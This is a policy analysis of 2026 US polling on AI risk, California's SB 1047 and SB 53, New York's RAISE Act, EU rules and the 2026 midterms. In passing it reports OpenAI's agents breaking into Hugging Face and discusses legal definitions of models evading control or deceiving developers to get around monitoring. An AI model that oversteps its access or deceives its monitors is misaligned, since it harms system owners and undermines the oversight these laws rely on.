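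Americans' feelings about AI are more mixed than their views on policy. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that a majority of Americans see its current effect on society as mixed, while 35 per cent call it negative and 10 per cent positive. A politician who says that AI brings both benefits and dangers is telling many voters what they already think. But people can have mixed feelings about a technology and still want strict rules for it.

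*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. It excludes polls of volunteer online panels because they can produce absurd results. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 per cent when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

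How far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 per cent said harm while 34 per cent said good. In June, Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned, 37 per cent chose the middle answer and 9 per cent were more excited. The questions differ in other ways, but much of the apparent enthusiasm in the Quinnipiac poll seems to be mild.

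Concern has also risen unevenly. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. The share has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then. Pew's latest survey came before the news of the Hugging Face break-in, but Quinnipiac repeated its question about harm in September, after the break-in and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The share expecting more harm was 53 per cent, two points lower than in March. That question was about people's day-to-day lives, so someone who had just begun to fear an AI takeover could still have expected AI to be helpful in their own.

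### Belief in extinction risk

Quinnipiac's best-known finding is that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is literally defensible, but someone who puts the risk at either 1 or 50 per cent could reasonably be "somewhat concerned".

Other wordings give much lower figures. In March 2026 the online polling company YouGov asked about technology in general, whereas YouGov (2023) had asked 20,810 adults about AI specifically. Jain reports a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters how likely extinction was.

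| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that "a technology will cause the end of the human race" | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
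| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile if people answer literally. AI is a technology, so anyone who worries about AI ending the human race should also worry about technology ending it, yet far more people expressed concern in response to the narrower question. The word "potentially" must account for some of the difference, because something can potentially threaten survival without being likely to end it. The polls also took place six months apart, with the break-in and Coxon's warning in between, and YouGov uses the kind of volunteer panel that Roser excluded. Separating these causes would require giving each wording to a random half of one sample.

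Even answers about likelihood may not reflect a settled belief, because many people seem willing to call almost any catastrophe somewhat likely if a pollster suggests it. In an earlier YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44 per cent of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70 per cent said the same of nuclear weapons, 62 per cent of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion.

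Low knowledge could push the figures either way. Someone who has never thought about loss of control may choose "somewhat concerned" because the question makes it sound serious, or may answer that they don't know. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026. Among people who didn't use AI, 23 per cent were unsure whether to rate it positively or negatively, compared with 5 per cent of heavy users, who were also less negative. But in YouGov's survey of nine threats, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Familiarity seems to make people like AI more without reassuring them about the worst case, although the early users in YouGov's survey may have been unusual.

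Quinnipiac also asked which danger concerned people more. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A government that limits its claims about catastrophic AI risk to misuse is therefore addressing the more common fear, but leaving out the one that concerned a third of respondents more. The question didn't let people answer that both concerned them equally.

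### How AI ranks among voters' priorities

Pollsters measure an issue's salience by asking people to name the most important problem in their own words, or to choose their top issues from a list. People are less likely to name AI in answer to an open question, because they have to think of it unprompted. Even with a list, only 6 per cent of people chose AI in Jain's poll.

In that poll, 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, which is roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely. They were hardly more likely than other voters to rank AI as a top issue. Perhaps they thought extinction was far off, thought politicians could do nothing about it, or had answered the extinction question without much conviction.

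Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. His main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He brought up the *Terminator* films himself, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." One interview can't explain a national poll, but a voter who feels that way has little reason to choose a candidate because of AI.

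The September warnings did not make AI voters' top issue. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) describes a record for inflation, which had already led for four years. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey in which living costs also ranked well ahead of AI. These pollsters asked different questions from Jain's, so the results don't show how far AI rose between June and November. Even if it had doubled from 6 per cent, AI could still have been far behind living costs.

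Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. This shows which way AI would move a voter if the candidates were otherwise equal. Real candidates also differ on inflation, abortion and party, so the figure doesn't measure how much AI matters to voters, though campaigners can easily read it that way.

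AI may matter more to voters when it involves a data centre near their homes. EconoTimes mentions a separate poll in which 72 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49 per cent opposed, 30 per cent neutral and 21 per cent in favour. Offering a neutral answer probably lowered Annenberg's figure for opposition, though opposition may also have grown since then. Local opposition can give candidates a reason to talk about AI, but the voters they attract this way may care about electricity bills and have no view on alignment.

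### Party differences before and after the "hoax" posts

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the two parties were equally concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and a year later Democrats were more concerned. The change was almost entirely on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov had published that comparison by 15 September, the day after Trump called the danger a hoax, so his posts can't explain much of the change.

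Republicans and Democrats had also diverged in their views of AI companies by then. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the two groups had viewed the companies similarly in 2024. Two years later, 44 per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats. The newspaper noted that the change coincided with an administration that favoured the industry.

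Measuring the posts' effect on public opinion requires comparing polls from before and after 14 September. In late May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers the week after the posts.

| Dates | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 (Pew Research Center) | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
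| 29 May–1 June 2026 (YouGov) | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| 22–28 June 2026 (Pew, in Roser) | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| 18–21 September 2026 (YouGov) | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| 24–28 September 2026 (Labow) | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |

The gap between the parties on the pace of AI appears to have grown from 5 points to 22 in four months. It is unclear how much of this is due to Trump's posts, because different organisations ran the two polls with different panels, and Democrats also heard Coxon's and Amodei's warnings in the same weeks. To test the effect of the posts fairly, one pollster would have to ask the same question just before and just after them.

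These polls show polarisation in the sense of a widening gap between the parties, which began before September, but they don't show the parties taking opposite sides. Ten days after their president had called the danger a hoax, more than half of Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. Labow also found that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about environmental damage and competition with other countries.

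### Trust in the people who would make the rules

Many Americans who want rules on AI trust neither party to write them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders also report that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would do a better job.

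Trust in government partly depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat who doubts that Trump's officials can regulate AI may still want much stricter regulation. Americans trust company leaders even less. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in them, which is a problem for an accord under which companies police one another.

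### Britain, Canada and other countries

American figures can't show whether British voters stood on Kanishka Narayan's middle ground. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British surveys that predates autumn 2026, found mixed evidence on whether people viewed AI positively or negatively. It suggested that both publics may lean towards concern, and warned against applying its findings to other parts of the world.

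*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. An optimistic speech about AI should therefore be better received in New Delhi than in London or Ottawa. But a British or Canadian minister can learn little from this general nervousness about whether voters would accept a ban on superintelligence, or whether they trust the government to regulate AI.

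### Support for a halt, and the word "extreme"

Support for stopping AI development varies even more with the question asked than fear of extinction does. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they agreed or disagreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled, and 82 per cent agreed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another group that campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent supported stopping development until safety can be evaluated.

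Agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they hear, may have inflated the highest figure, 82 per cent. A pollster can measure this bias by reading the opposite statement to a comparable group. If 40 per cent of that group agreed that companies should be free to build such systems without first showing they can control them, the two figures would add up to 122 per cent. At least 22 per cent of people would then have agreed with either statement, and firm support for the original would be at most 60 per cent.

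Something similar may have happened in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. That figure and the one for a pause add up to well over 100 per cent, which means many respondents must have supported both. They were probably expressing a general wish for caution. Quinnipiac made people choose between the two, and most of those who wanted restraint chose a slowdown. That makes 30 per cent the best of the three estimates of how many Americans prefer a halt. The estimate covers only a temporary halt, though, and a permanent ban on superintelligence is a stronger demand.

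Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly under compulsory rules, and this position has substantial Republican support, so it is not extreme in terms of numbers. Neither is worrying about human survival, although only about a quarter of voters have called extinction likely. A large minority of Americans, 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll, prefers a halt, while only about 8 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. A politician who presents "doomers" and "accelerationists" as matching fringes is therefore treating two positions with very different levels of support as equal.

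## What became law and what happened in elections

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made AI developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then a year later signed a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom spoke of striking a balance both times.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The first bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut down any model it controlled. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. According to the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), the bill would also have created a Board of Frontier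 Models to oversee development, and placed duties on companies that provided the computing power.

Wiener mainly argued that lawmakers should act before AI caused harm. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as saying, "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," and lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among his supporters. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, replied that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at "tremendous risk". Some academics feared that developers who released models openly would be liable for what others did with altered copies.

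Newsom objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also complained that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

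Newsom's objection to regulating models by size is reasonable for a general AI law but weaker for a bill about catastrophes. The most capable models are the most likely to help someone build a weapon or to escape control, and in 2024 capability depended heavily on size. The law he signed a year later also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so either he had changed his mind or size was not his main concern.

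Of the four labels, "deferred" best fits his treatment of the warning. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules better grounded in evidence and said that regulating such a young technology would require "a delicate balance".

Newsom also asked a group of experts to help the state develop guardrails. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave Wiener the "green light" to put its findings into his next bill.

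### What survived in SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and said the law balanced protecting communities with letting the AI industry thrive. The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls SB 53 the first law of its kind in the United States and SB 1047 a stricter version of it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

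- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 1047 had not listed loss of control as a separate category. In this respect, the milder law states the catastrophic claim more plainly than SB 1047 did, and it counts as "adopted". Wiener gave up most of the duties that would have followed from that claim.

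| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it and follow it | Large developers publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; publish a report on each new model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch off models it controls | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Computing providers | Must check customers who could train a covered model | Dropped |
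| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Oversight | New state board | Existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

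Some of the narrowing happened late. In July 2025, SB 53 still protected contractors who reported dangers, according to the California Assembly's analysis of that version. Amendments removed that protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis for the Legislature.

A change to the definition of an incident may matter more than either. According to the California Assembly's later analysis, legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

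Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, but SB 1047 would probably still have required a report within 72 hours. Its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if that raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, the milder law, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report unless the agents had also deceived it. SB 53 may therefore not have required a report of this near miss, though near misses are often the best warning a regulator gets.

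### A first step or paperwork

One argument that SB 53 was a workable first step is that Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both campaigned for SB 1047, went on to sponsor it. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), their joint statement with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto of SB 1047 a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Both groups presumably sponsored SB 53 because they preferred a weak law to none.

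SB 53 also makes companies' safety policies enforceable. Before 2026 a company could publish a policy and ignore it, but now the attorney general can seek a penalty. The law covers models that a company uses only internally, which is where AI would first speed up AI research. Officials who learn what companies are doing could later write better rules.

On the less favourable reading, each company mostly chooses the standard it has to meet. A company with a vague plan can follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The penalty is also tiny for the largest developers. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which is about $1 million every 16 minutes.

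The public can't easily check which reading is right. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. Some secrecy is sensible, since a report could describe an unrepaired security hole. But it means that the lack of published incidents from the state is no evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

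On balance, SB 53 is more useful than a paperwork requirement because it makes it illegal for a company to lie about its safety work. But it gives the state no power to stop a model that a company has honestly described as dangerous.

### New York's bargain

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with large majorities from both parties. The bill required safety documents and incident reports within 72 hours, according to MultiState. It also barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

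In December Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the bill's text and proposed a replacement nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused, before reaching an agreement with the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The final version dropped the release ban. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*.

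Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new oversight office. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the version that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 as close to California's law, with added provisions on incidents, ownership and penalties. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53, the compromise in California, was the weak option in New York three months later. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) treats the result as a partial recovery by legislators. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, copying California would have made the RAISE Act stricter.

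### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but the binding articles refer more generally to systemic risks.

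These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 alone would be $489 million.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and education. The best-known European retreat on AI regulation therefore delayed protection from everyday harms but kept the duties closest to catastrophic risk in place. Critics who fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms could cite this, although the Commission said it aimed to simplify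 the rules.

### How candidates talked about AI

American voters had their first chance to react to all this on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44.

Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews attacked Senator Darline Graham as "Data Center Darline" and won. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that advertisements against Graham presented her as more interested in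 the president's data centre than in the cost of living.

Hashim and colleagues report that one campaign advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause extinction. But most campaigns talked about harms that voters could picture, in line with the recommendations from message tests in 2025. They criticised AI companies much more harshly than ministers in London or Ottawa did, but still described a narrower danger than extinction.

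### Money for and against regulation

Two large networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic. Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to embarrass politicians who accepted AI money.

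*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million of spending by industry-backed groups and $44.4 million by groups favouring regulation. The industry was divided, since Anthropic funded much of the campaign for regulation.

| Group | Result in the general election |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive |
| Public First | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
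| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |

The apparently perfect record in the last two rows counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and nine of the ten people on the combined list were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing against the party. In Florida's 25th district, the industry network backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won there too.

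Of the 15 defeated House Republicans that Newsweek counted, it rated 13 as AI "boosters". That would be evidence that supporting AI hurt them only if boosters were less common among House Republicans who won in equally close districts. Win rates can also overstate the influence of political spenders. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency network that advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent but won only 10 of 18 competitive races. Its other wins came from candidates who were likely to win anyway.

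A swing toward one party can't explain the result of a primary, because all the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future defeated Bores despite spending less, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

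Scott Wiener, whose two bills had made him an enemy of many of Leading the Future's backers, won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. A Democrat was always likely to hold that seat.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters also decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement.

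Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas that voted for restrictions. This result is clearer than any from the congressional races because a ballot measure has no party label and covers one subject. However, the 41 places were not a random sample of the country, since many of the measures reached the ballot because residents were already angry about a project.

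People objected to data centres mainly over electricity, water and the local environment. Focus-group participants called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Persily thought wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, which is plausible, but few people were voting because of concerns about AI alignment.

Their votes could still affect it. Training advanced models requires data centres, and Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Goldman Sachs warned temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American capacity. A ban on data centres over their water use might therefore slow AI development more than SB 53, which doesn't limit it. But companies could build elsewhere, and slowing a company down would not necessarily make it more careful.

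### Did AI decide votes?

Hashim, writing in Transformer the day after the election, thought that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale called AI "newly prominent" among many apparent factors but did not say how much it mattered. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

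Both sides could cite polling on how much AI influenced voters. A Republican polling firm found that AI drove 1 per cent of votes, while 56 per cent of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. The two figures are compatible if the first poll asked voters for their main reason and the second asked whether AI was one of several. A voter angry about an electricity bill, for example, might name the economy as the main reason and still say that AI was a factor.

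Hashim's judgment fits this evidence best. AI probably helped Democrats by giving them a fresh example of high prices and corporate influence, as *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026) also suggests. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so they would very likely have won without the issue. There is even less reason to think that fear of losing control of AI decided many votes.

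The election may affect AI law anyway. Rijo (2026) reports in *Democrats win Congress* that the result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan has claimed a mandate for national rules in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The law would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Donald Trump's signature. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to disagree among themselves about what to pass.

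### Why the results can't isolate framing

Researchers can't measure what centrist framing contributed in the 2026 campaign because there were no similar places where politicians described AI differently and little else changed. In the four months before the vote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, Trump called the danger a hoax, and campaign groups spent tens of millions of dollars. Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in races where AI hardly came up.

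Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act while Trump was preparing an executive order against state AI laws and technology companies were lobbying hard. She may have wanted a moderate law, feared a federal challenge, or given in to the companies. Any of these could have produced the same text, so the text alone doesn't show why she rewrote it.

Newsom's decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to a useful comparison. He appealed to balance both when he vetoed the first bill and when he signed the second, so the appeal can't explain why he decided differently. The obvious explanation is the bills' contents, along with the expert report and a year of negotiation with the companies the law would regulate.
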